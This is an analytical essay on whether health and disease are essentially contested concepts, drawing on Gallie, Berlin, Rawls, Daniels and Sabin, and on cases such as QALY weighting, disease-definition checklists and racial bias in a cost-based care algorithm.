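In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), Gallie imagines a sport in which teams bowl at something like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the season never ends. One team relies on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays best. They all admire the same earlier players but disagree about what mattered most in how those players bowled. Gallie thinks disputes about art, democracy and social justice are like this, in that no argument can end them even though every side has respectable arguments and evidence.

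His first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. The last two distinguish it from a concept that people are simply confused about.

| Gallie's condition | Does health meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits someone with a valued achievement | In part, because everyone values health, but much of it is luck |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as moving about and being free of pain |
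| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes, as the different value sets do |
| What counts as success can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes, for example when people learn to live for decades with diabetes |
| Users know that others contest their use, and argue back | Philosophers and campaigners do, but most patients don't |
| All sides accept the authority of an original model | Doubtful |
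| Competition between the uses helps to improve the achievement | Sometimes |

The sixth condition, a model that rival camps are all trying to live up to, is the hardest for health to meet. Everyone agrees that a heart attack is unhealthy, but that agreement doesn't provide such a model. Without one, Gallie can't answer the critic who says that people are using one word for different things. Bowker (2026) applies Gallie's idea to medical education in *When I say essentially contested concept*, and also warns that not every contested concept qualifies. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, blames the obscurity of Gallie's original thesis for people's differing interpretations of it.

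Gallie says that an essentially contested concept is never decisively defeated in the way that most scientific theories eventually are. Yet the dispute about whether homosexuality is a disease has nearly ended in some countries. American psychiatrists were deeply divided over it in 1974, whereas every group in the Finnish survey largely agreed that it isn't one. A follower of Gallie could answer that people can settle one application of a concept while the concept itself stays contested. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. Gallie also accepts that the contest can do too much harm, for instance if the people involved neglected their proper work to pursue it. An authority that must set a budget by April may be in that position.

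### One word with several jobs

Shapiro and Roberts point out that we group tomatoes with lettuce in recipes and with oranges in biology. Neither grouping is a mistake. "Disease" may cause trouble because people use it for several purposes at once. Hofmann distinguishes illness (a person's own experience of a harmful condition), disease (what health professionals consider harmful) and sickness (a social role that may excuse someone from work). When a doctor says "I cannot find disease", she may mean only that the patient has no condition she can identify, but the patient may hear that she doesn't believe he feels ill.

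*Boundaries of Disease* describes another use of the word "disease". Medicine now defines some diseases by a level of a measurement, such as blood pressure, that raises the risk of other diseases and that doctors can safely change. The paper describes these as at best categories of justified treatment. On that view, "hypertension" identifies people whom doctors are justified in treating, although the word sounds as if it describes something wrong with the body.

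If mixed purposes were the whole problem, giving each purpose its own word would end the disputes. That approach works fairly well for blood pressure, since the two guidelines largely agree about which high-risk patients should take drugs and disagree more about the name. Separate terms might also have satisfied both the researchers who wanted "old age" in the WHO's classification and the doctors who objected to it.

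Specifying the purpose works less well for quality weights. NICE uses them mainly to decide which treatments the health service should pay for, and people who disagree about whether the public or blind patients should set the weight for blindness can all share that purpose. Likewise, an economist who favours a 3% discount rate and one who favours zero may both want to know how to spend the same budget.

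### Real goods in conflict

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that people must choose between ends that are all worth pursuing, and that some of these choices involve a real loss whatever they decide. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Berlin for the further claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights for them, and better data would not reveal any.

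The health authority had to make choices like this at nearly every step, such as when it set a weight for blindness or chose between absolute and proportional shortfall. Each option it rejected would have protected something people reasonably care about.

If this explanation is right, informed people who share a purpose will still disagree, and many will be torn. Oregon's commissioners seem to have been torn between total benefit and saving lives when they corrected their own formula by hand.

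Spizzirri concludes from Berlin's pluralism that no utility function, meaning a formula that gives every outcome a number, can represent human values completely. This conclusion depends on values having no common measure, which is a stronger claim than that people have many values. Someone who values both justice and mercy can still have a definite view about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Plural values also don't explain every oddity in the surveys, such as why the Australian students answered differently after a change of name. Still, conflicts between values seem to cause most of the trouble once the authority starts to weight and add. The earlier disputes about which conditions are diseases probably come more from open texture and mixed purposes.

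### Does medicine need a definition?

Even if most cases are clear, health professionals disagree about some conditions. In *Do health professionals have a prototype concept of disease?*, Hofmann (2017) asked 200 Norwegian health professionals to rate how typical various conditions are as diseases, from 0 to 10. Lung cancer averaged 9.91 and heart attack 9.79, while pregnancy averaged 0.40 and homosexuality 0.26. Answers varied widely for conditions in between, such as obesity, which averaged 4.54 with a standard deviation of 3.58.

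Hofmann concludes that health professionals have no shared prototype of disease, meaning a set of best examples to which they compare other conditions. That seems too strong, because his respondents agreed closely at both ends, and one would expect uncertainty in the middle if they did share a prototype. At least one of his figures must also be wrong, because he reports a standard deviation of 5.94 for Asperger's syndrome, which can't be much more than 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

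Philosophers usually think the clear cases are of limited use for choosing between rival definitions, because the definitions can all get them right. In *Experimental philosophy of medicine and the concepts of health and disease*, Veit (2021) takes this argument from the philosopher Maël Lemoine and hopes that surveys will enlarge the set of uncontroversial cases. A sceptic can reply that if two definitions agree about nearly every patient a doctor sees, the doctor has little reason to care which is right.

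In 1993 Germund Hesslow went further and argued that doctors don't need the distinction between health and disease for most of their decisions. As the treatment thresholds showed, deciding whom to treat is separate from deciding who is ill. A court deciding whether a man was responsible for what he did should ask whether he could control his behaviour, which a diagnosis may not settle. An example from the Norwegian survey supports Hesslow. Doctors rated ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, at 7.95 for typicality as a disease and nurses rated it at 3.78, but the lower rating presumably wouldn't make any nurse hesitate to call a surgeon.

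The sceptic can add that scientists in every field choose concepts and cut-offs with values in mind. A researcher who sets a level of statistical significance weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a real effect. If doctors set the threshold for hypertension where treatment starts to do more good than harm, they make a similar judgement, and the threshold is value-laden only in the weak sense that Amoretti and Lalumera allow.

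This is a good answer to many of the disputes about definition. A couple who can't conceive, a widow in her eighth month of grief and a woman with abnormal cells in a milk duct all need to know what could help them and at what risk, but they don't need a theory of disease. *On the relevance and importance of the notion of disease* defends the opposite view, because decisions about what is a disease have ethical, social and economic consequences. It accepts that the concept isn't always used rationally in these decisions, and takes this as a further reason to clarify it. Hesslow's followers could say that insurers and courts should stop relying on the word. But an insurer that removed "disease" from its policies would need another threshold for paying, such as how breathless a customer must be.

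Dropping the word also doesn't help the authority with three programmes. To count QALYs, it needed quality weights, a view about discounting and a rule for adding up across people, none of which required calling anything a disease. The claim that most cases are clear is less reassuring here too, because a cut-off usually runs through the mild end of a scale, where there are many people. Moving one waist cut-off changed the status of about 40 million Americans, even though everyone agrees about the most severe cases. Astronomers had to choose a definition of "planet" as well, but their choice did not harm Pluto, whereas patients who lose out under a discount rate can reasonably ask for a justification.

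### Three claims that people run together

Once someone accepts that values help to determine what health is, it is easy to slide from one claim to another:

- Specifying health requires value judgements.
- No value judgement about health is correct.
- No adequate specification of health exists.

There is good evidence for the first claim, at least once the authority has to measure health and add it up, though naturalists still deny it for the definition of disease. The other two claims need separate arguments.

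The need for a value judgement in measuring health doesn't show that every such judgement is mistaken or arbitrary. Suppose a year of life matters equally at every age, whatever anyone thinks. Someone designing a measure of health would still have to make a value judgement about whether to weight years by age, and would be right not to. The supposition may be false, but it only has to be consistent to show that a judgement can be both necessary and correct. Disagreement doesn't show that every judgement is mistaken or arbitrary either, since two doctors can disagree about an X-ray when one of them is right.

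The second claim also has an unwelcome consequence. Samuel Cartwright diagnosed a disease in slaves who tried to escape. If no value judgement about health is correct, we can still say that he had no evidence of a fault in their minds, but not that he was mistaken to regard a wish for freedom as bad for them. Some philosophers accept this consequence because they think no moral judgement about anything is correct, but they don't base that view on the difficulty of defining health.

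Whether the third claim is true depends on what "adequate" means. A specification could count as adequate if two officials who use it get the same answer, if it gets the agreed cases right, and if its designers can give good reasons for the disputed choices. Requiring value judgements doesn't prevent any of this. Building the 1993 value set required judgements at every stage, but two officials who use it will give the same patient the same weight. The value set has faults, including the large gap just below full health, but people found them and replaced it with something better.

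The second claim doesn't entail the third either. Neither side of the road is the correct side to drive on, yet a law that picks one is adequate. Health differs from traffic in that a bad definition can hurt people even when everyone follows it, but the example still shows that a rule can be adequate without being uniquely correct.

The third claim seems plausible mainly because people expect more than adequacy. They may want a specification that answers every case in advance, which open texture makes unlikely, or one that is better than all its rivals, which parity or plural values may rule out. But if every quality weight from 0.7 to 0.9 is equally defensible, the authority can acceptably choose any of them.

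### Harm

Harm, which doctors have long promised not to do, raises some of the same difficulties. Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients with an infection would survive without treatment. One drug saves 30 of the other 50 and injures nobody. A second saves 40 of them but kills 10 patients who would have lived without treatment. Although 80 patients survive under either drug, the second seems to have harmed people and the first does not. We can see this difference only by comparing what happened to each patient with what would have happened without treatment.

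*Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes designing algorithms that can make such comparisons. It argues that algorithms whose objectives depend only on what actually happens can't reliably avoid harm. The authors don't claim to have solved the whole problem, and they expect algorithms that avoid harm in their sense to go wrong when relying on a mistaken model of the world.

Some of the difficulty with the two drugs comes from missing information, since nobody can tell which ten patients would have survived the infection if the second drug hadn't killed them. Even with their names, a doctor would have to choose what to compare the drug with, because a patient may do better on it than with no treatment but worse than with the usual one. She would also have to decide whether killing ten people who would have lived is worse than failing to save ten others, since a person can care both about how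 many patients survive and about not killing any of them.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that nobody can specify harm completely, and advises AI researchers to build systems that stay safe without a complete specification. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about which situations are harmful, and let H(O) be its entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is before we know anything. Let I be the content of the specification, and let I(O; I), the mutual information, be the amount of that uncertainty which the specification removes. Young's theorem is

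I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty about harm always remains. The proof sketch says that O is external to the specification and therefore contains information that I lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, so no specification is perfect.

The first step assumes the conclusion. A record can remove all uncertainty about something outside it. If you toss a fair coin and write down the result, the coin isn't part of the paper, yet the paper removes the full bit of uncertainty about how it landed. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain all the information about its territory, but a specification of harm only has to classify situations correctly. Young also suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree, and gives an example where disagreement about medical triage comes to 0.8 bits. But the entropy would also be about 0.8 bits if everyone agreed on which situations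 were harmful and about a quarter of them were.

Another tension in the argument is that the theorem requires one true answer in every case, yet Young says the meaning of "harm" is irreducibly ambiguous when a hospital must choose between five moderately injured patients and one severely injured one. If there is no true answer about which choice is more harmful, a specification can't be incomplete for leaving it out.

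A weaker claim still holds, that rules written in advance will probably have to be applied to cases nobody foresaw. Young considers the objection that doctors manage without a complete definition of harm, and replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in more areas of life, and don't start with human values. These are good reasons to worry about mistakes in a specification, but they don't show that every specification is inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise say that research on specification errors can establish particular ways of failing but not, by itself, how likely a catastrophe is. Spizzirri objects only to specifications closed to revision, and thinks that even these are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision.

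### Social justice

Social justice shows the conflict between values more plainly than health does. Gallie describes two popular ideas of it. The first is that people should receive what they have earned. The second is that people should work together to provide what a worthwhile life requires, and that everyone who takes part should get enough for such a life. He thinks any serious morality contains both, and he observes that parents sometimes encourage a child to show what she can do and sometimes to help out for the sake of the family.

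Suppose a clinic has £10,000 to share between two nurses. One did most of the extra work during an epidemic, and the other is struggling to pay for her son's care. Everyone knows these facts. Separate words for justice by merit and justice by need would make the discussion clearer, but both nurses would still have a claim to the same money. The manager could split it equally, but each nurse would then get less than she would under the idea of justice that favours her.

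Gallie didn't think all values are like this. The everyday use of the central concepts of ethics seemed to him to allow only one description. If harm is one of those concepts, the example of the two drugs suggests he was too optimistic.

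## Settling on a definition and checking it

The clinic manager has to divide the £10,000 even if nobody can tell her which idea of justice is correct. Similarly, the members of a health authority may never agree on a discount rate or on how bad blindness is, but they can't spend the budget until they settle on a specification.

### Starting from the purpose

People who disagree about what health is may still agree about what they need the concept for. Lalumera (2025), in *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy*, starts from a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. You state a goal, check whether existing concepts serve it, and propose a better concept if they don't. Such a proposal recommends how to use a word instead of describing how people already use it, so critics can't refute it with a counterexample and can only give reasons against adopting it. Lalumera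 thinks the method stops too early. She adds a stage called conceptual choice, which is for deciding whether the goal is worth pursuing, how it ranks against other goals, and who is entitled to set it.

Her main example is Huber's definition of health as the ability to adapt and manage one's own life. One goal was to let old and chronically ill people count as healthy, and the definition achieves that. Another was to measure health from the patient's point of view, so Huber's group listed 32 aspects of health. Two researchers who tested the list in 2019 found parts of it incomprehensible and saw no clear reason for including some items and leaving out others. A third goal was to reduce unnecessary treatment. Huber describes an elderly woman with a bad hip and failing eyes who cared most about her eyes, because she wanted to see her relatives. Critics reply that a doctor who asked the woman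 what she wanted could have left her hip alone under any definition of health.

The most serious criticism is about inequality. Lalumera imagines a poor single mother with chronic bronchitis who works nights as a cleaner and says she feels fairly well. A young man with a permanent job has the same illness, stays at home and says he can't manage. On Huber's definition she seems healthier than he does, but she may be working only because she can't afford to stop. An official using this definition to look for differences in health between rich and poor would miss her. Lalumera concludes that the definition suits research on older patients in rich societies but not measuring the health of a whole population.

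Van der Linden and Schermer (2024), in *Exploring health and disease concepts in healthcare practice*, asked people in Dutch health care what they use these concepts for. They interviewed 17 doctors, policymakers, patient representatives and other experts, and analysed 16 of the interviews because one recording failed. They found three functions:

- *Politics and strategy.* A definition can be broad and idealistic here, because its users want to change policy.
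- *Institutions and social life.* A diagnosis helps to decide who gets treatment paid for, who gets sick pay and who gets sympathy. One participant observed that patients with dementia don't receive flowers and get-well cards.
- *Clinical care and research.* Researchers often want a narrow definition. If taking part in social life is part of health, they can't easily study whether it causes health.

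The participants also described five problems. Some patients are ill without any disease that doctors can identify, and may lose benefits as a result. Biomedical and holistic approaches can conflict, as when a rheumatologist's tests look good but the patient is suffering badly. Doctors want clear thresholds but doubt that they exist. Results from trials, whose typical subject is a middle-aged man, may not apply to an old woman with several diseases. Specialists misunderstand each other. For example, some neurologists diagnose Alzheimer's disease from a protein in the brain and others from symptoms, and the two methods don't identify the same patients.

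Van der Linden and Schermer chose people who had spoken out about such problems or who worked where problems seemed likely, so the study can't show how common the problems are. It does suggest that one definition won't serve every purpose, and none of the participants thought a definition could be both exhaustive and useful. Some worried that having several would make communication harder. The greater danger is probably using a definition outside the setting it was made for. For example, a sick-pay office that used the WHO's definition would have to pay people for being lonely.

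Once the authority has chosen a purpose, its members can still disagree about weights and priorities. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to proceed.

### Narrowing a principle

General principles often conflict or give no clear answer. In his 1990 article *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, Henry Richardson suggests rewriting a principle to include when, how and for whom it applies. The rewriting must ensure that anyone who follows the new version also satisfies the original.

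The principle that the most severely ill should come first doesn't settle whether a woman who has had a painful disease for 40 years has priority over a man who developed it yesterday, if both will suffer equally from now on. Sandman and Juth (2024), in *Severity and Temporality in Healthcare Priority Setting*, argue for an approach that is specific to the condition, neutral about time and limited to what can still be affected. If that excludes past suffering, which no treatment can change, the two patients have equal priority.

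But "the most severely ill come first, counting everything they have already suffered" also narrows the original principle, and it favours the woman. Richardson's method shows the members their options, but they need some other reason to prefer one version. He would have them choose the one that fits best with everything else they accept.

### Adjusting principles and judgements together

John Rawls called this kind of fit reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You begin with confident judgements about cases, leaving out any you made in anger or from self-interest. You then look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you give up whichever you have less reason to believe, and you continue until nothing needs changing.

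Oregon's commissioners did half of this when they used their judgements to correct the formula. They could also have used it to reconsider a judgement, by asking whether 150 people with toothache really matter less than one with appendicitis.

A set of beliefs can fit together and still be terrible. Samuel Cartwright's diagnosis of runaway slaves fitted his other opinions about slavery. The philosopher Norman Daniels argued that our principles and judgements must also fit our wider theories, including what we know about people and societies. Cartwright's beliefs would fail that test. The test excludes much prejudice, but two careful people could still end up with different discount rates.

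### Agreeing on the case but not the reason

Members can sometimes decide a case without agreeing on a theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges often agree on a verdict even when they can't agree on why it is right. Suppose a committee has to decide whether to pay for therapy for the widow who is still grieving intensely after eight months. All three members vote yes, but for different reasons. One thinks she has a disorder, another thinks her grief is normal but wants to relieve it, and the third expects the therapy to prevent a costly depression.

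Whole countries seem to have done the same with severity. Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden have formally made it a criterion for setting priorities, as *Public values for drug reimbursement priority setting in China's basic medical insurance* notes. Yet *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* still examines whether the reason for it is egalitarian or prioritarian. Egalitarians want to reduce the gap between the sick and the healthy, while prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, even if nobody else is better off. According to *Is a larger patient benefit always better in healthcare priority setting?*, there is no example of a country or health system that sets its priorities by a single abstract theory.

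The disadvantage appears with the next case. If the widow applies for a disability pension, the member who thinks she has a disorder may vote yes and the other two no. The committee also can't easily explain its decision to somebody it turns down, because it never agreed on a reason.

### Conditions for a fair decision

Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin thought that people who lose out are owed an explanation. In 1997, writing about American health insurers, they proposed four conditions for a fair decision about rationing:

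1. The organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all accept, would consider relevant.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the organisation will revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the first three conditions.

In 1995 a health authority in Cambridge refused to pay £75,000 for further treatment for Jaymee Bowen, a ten-year-old with leukaemia. Her doctors thought the treatment would be hard on her and would probably fail. A judge told the authority to reconsider, saying it had to do more than "toll the bell of tight resources", but the Court of Appeal overruled him the same day. An anonymous donor paid for treatment, and Jaymee died the following year. Under Daniels and Sabin's conditions, the authority could still have refused,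 but it would have had to publish its reasons and give her father a way to challenge them without going to court.

These conditions exclude bribery and prejudice, but they often leave several options open. A committee could meet them all using either the public's weight for blindness or blind patients' weight. Daniels and Sabin would accept this, because they proposed the conditions for cases where people can't agree on principles. A patient who gets nothing may reasonably object that a fair procedure can still produce an unjust result. The conditions give her some protection, because she can see the reasoning and challenge it. By this standard, Britain's 2026 decision to let NICE make some changes without consulting the public was a step backwards.

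### Asking a panel of citizens

Expert committees may not share the public's idea of health. Lalumera cites a Dutch study in which people with less education described health mainly as being free of illness and able to function, while people with more education mentioned enjoying life and healthy habits. An authority can consult a citizens' jury to hear from both groups. *Do consumer voices in health-care citizens' juries matter?* describes the usual design, in which organisers select about 12 to 24 people by stratified random sampling so that the group includes different kinds of people. The jurors usually spend three to five days questioning expert witnesses and deliberating, then reach a consensus or vote.

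In a study published in 2008, Charlotte Paul and colleagues asked a jury of eleven women in their forties in New Zealand whether the government should offer breast screening to all women of that age. The jurors heard evidence about how many deaths screening might prevent, how often it misses cancers and how often it gives healthy women false alarms. Ten of the eleven voted against the programme, mainly because the test is inaccurate at that age and can do harm. In terms of the treatment threshold, they were judging how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, after learning how common each is. A telephone survey would have left little time to explain overdiagnosis before asking for an opinion.

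But eleven women can't represent a country, and whoever chooses the witnesses can influence the verdict. Organisers can reduce the first problem by putting the same question to several juries. *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* reports on three that met in Britain in 2023, two online and one in person. Organisers can also check what the discussion changed. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* describes a jury in Edmonton, Canada, on drugs for very rare diseases. The jurors rated the importance of four criteria before and after the hearings: the number of patients, their initial health, their prognosis without treatment and the health they could expect to gain.

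### A checklist for changing a definition

Panels of doctors change the definitions of diseases quite often, and they frequently widen them. Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, found no existing guidance on how to do this, so a working group of 13 people wrote a checklist. It has eight items:

1. how the new definition differs from the old one;
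2. how many more or fewer people will have the disease;
3. what prompted the change;
4. how well the new definition predicts who will come to harm;
5. how precise and accurate it is;
6. the possible benefits;
7. the possible harms;
8. the balance between the two.

Their example is gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that first appears in pregnancy. A large study had found that the risk of problems such as an unusually large baby rises steadily with the mother's blood sugar, with no natural threshold. In 2010 an international panel set the threshold where the odds of certain problems were 1.75 times the odds at average blood sugar. American experts estimated that this would double or triple the number of women diagnosed. If the panel had used the second item on the checklist, it would have considered that figure before choosing the threshold.

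Researchers in New Zealand later tested the threshold by randomly assigning about 4,000 pregnant women to diagnosis by a lower or a higher one. The lower threshold led to a diagnosis for 15.3% of women and the higher one for 6.1%, but the share of unusually large babies was almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.9%. Among women whose blood sugar fell between the two thresholds, those who were treated had fewer large babies, but this benefit was too small to be visible across the whole group. Somebody must still decide whether it justifies the extra diagnoses.

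A later review, which reprints the items as the *Checklist for Modifying Disease Definitions*, applied them to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which American psychiatrists had raised the age limit for the first symptoms from 7 to 12. But the checklist will miss some changes because nobody proposes them. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* points out that a disease can also change when doctors adopt a new test or gradually shift the threshold they use in practice. Korea's extra thyroid cancers came from a new use of ultrasound, without any panel widening the definition. Panels can also define the same disease differently, and Kawtharany, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed framework for unifying disease definitions in guideline development*, offer a way to make definitions consistent across guidelines.

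### Clear cases and changed assumptions

However the authority reaches its specification, it can test the result before using it. One way to test it is to apply it to cases that nobody disputes. The SF-36 fails this test when a fracture scores lower than leukaemia. Lalumera notes a similar problem in an American experiment that tried to measure health in the WHO's broad sense from 1971 to 1982. Losing a loved one counted as a decline in health even if the mourner's physical and mental health had not changed.

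A measure can fail the test and still be good for another purpose. The fracture score is right if the authority wants to know who needs help with the shopping this week, but not if it wants to know whose illness is more serious. Designers should write down their clear cases and the intended use before they see any results. Otherwise they will be tempted to decide that an awkward case wasn't so clear. Passing the test is only weak evidence for a definition, since rival definitions usually pass it too.

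The authority can also change each of its value choices and see whether the ranking changes. Let w be the quality weight for moderate itching or pain, which applies to patients in both programme A and programme B. Without discounting, A gains 350 × (1 − w) QALYs, B gains 60 × w, and C gains 80. A beats C whenever w is below about 0.77, and beats B whenever w is below about 0.85. In the 1993 value set w is 0.796, so C ranks above A. But that weight is less than 0.03 above the threshold at which A would overtake C, and another survey could easily put it below.

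An analyst who changes only one choice at a time can miss a change in the ranking. Neither the new value set nor a 3% discount rate puts B first on its own, but the two together do.

If one programme comes first under every choice that members consider reasonable, they can fund it without resolving their disagreement. If the top programme depends on the choice, they know which disagreement matters most for the decision. They still have to say which choices are reasonable, because almost any ranking will change if the discount rate is set high enough.

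### When spending stood in for need

Many specifications replace the value itself with a stand-in that is easy to count. The authority can test a stand-in by checking whether people with the same score are equally well off in the way that matters.

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known failure in one widely used program. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated those with the highest predicted costs as the neediest.

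Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the extra help if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker, on average, than White patients to get the same score.

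The cause was the use of spending as a stand-in for health. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on them than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Simple averages would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients.

The test can be written as an equation. Let R be the score, let Y be the thing that matters, and let E[Y | R, group] be the average of Y among people in a group who have the score R. The score is unbiased between Black and White patients if

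E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The two sides were close when Y was cost, but not when Y was the number of chronic conditions. Anyone who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately would have approved it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the software would also have passed conventional tests of validity.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

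The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicts a combination of costs and health, which reduced the bias by 84% according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, or by 86% according to Chicago Booth. Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that cost is only one of several things that should guide selection and that the doctor's expertise matters most. That defence is reasonable for patients whose doctors reviewed them, but not for those selected automatically by their score.

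The corrected version also relies on a stand-in, a count of chronic conditions. This count leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care. It also doesn't show who would gain most from a nurse's attention, since the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme can help.

Since 2019, researchers have made this mistake easier to catch. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check of whether the thing developers predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method for comparing possible targets, such as total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and tests it on only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case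 to examine which patient data the software should use when its target is biased. A 2024 federal rule also required health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare patients, also uses spending as a proxy for need. It accounts for more than half of Medicare's spending, and its payment formula still relied on past spending patterns in August 2025. That month, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported on a study of more than 4.3 million people that tested two ways to make the payments fairer. One builds spending targets for certain racial and ethnic groups into the formula, and the other adjusts the payments afterwards. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) also presents formulas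 designed to reach "fair spending targets". Choosing those targets requires a judgement about what each group needs.

### Questions to ask about any specification of health

A reader who comes across a new definition, threshold or score can ask five questions about it:

- *What did its designers decide?* They should list their value choices, including any they made by default, such as a discount rate of zero. They should also show what the result would have been under the main alternatives.
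- *Who decided?* In 2013 Ray Moynihan and colleagues looked at expert panels on 14 common conditions in the United States. Ten of their 16 reports widened a definition and one narrowed it. On the panels that disclosed their interests, an average of 75% of members had ties to industry. This doesn't show that the ties caused the changes, but readers should know about them.
- *What is it for?* A score designed to compare two drugs in a trial may be a poor guide to which patient needs a nurse.
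- *Who loses?* The losers include people just outside a threshold, people who get a label and no benefit from it, and people whose problem the measure doesn't record, such as a patient whose main symptom is exhaustion when the questionnaire doesn't ask about tiredness.
- *How can people get it changed?* There should be a date for review, a way for patients to object, and a statement of what evidence would count against the current version.
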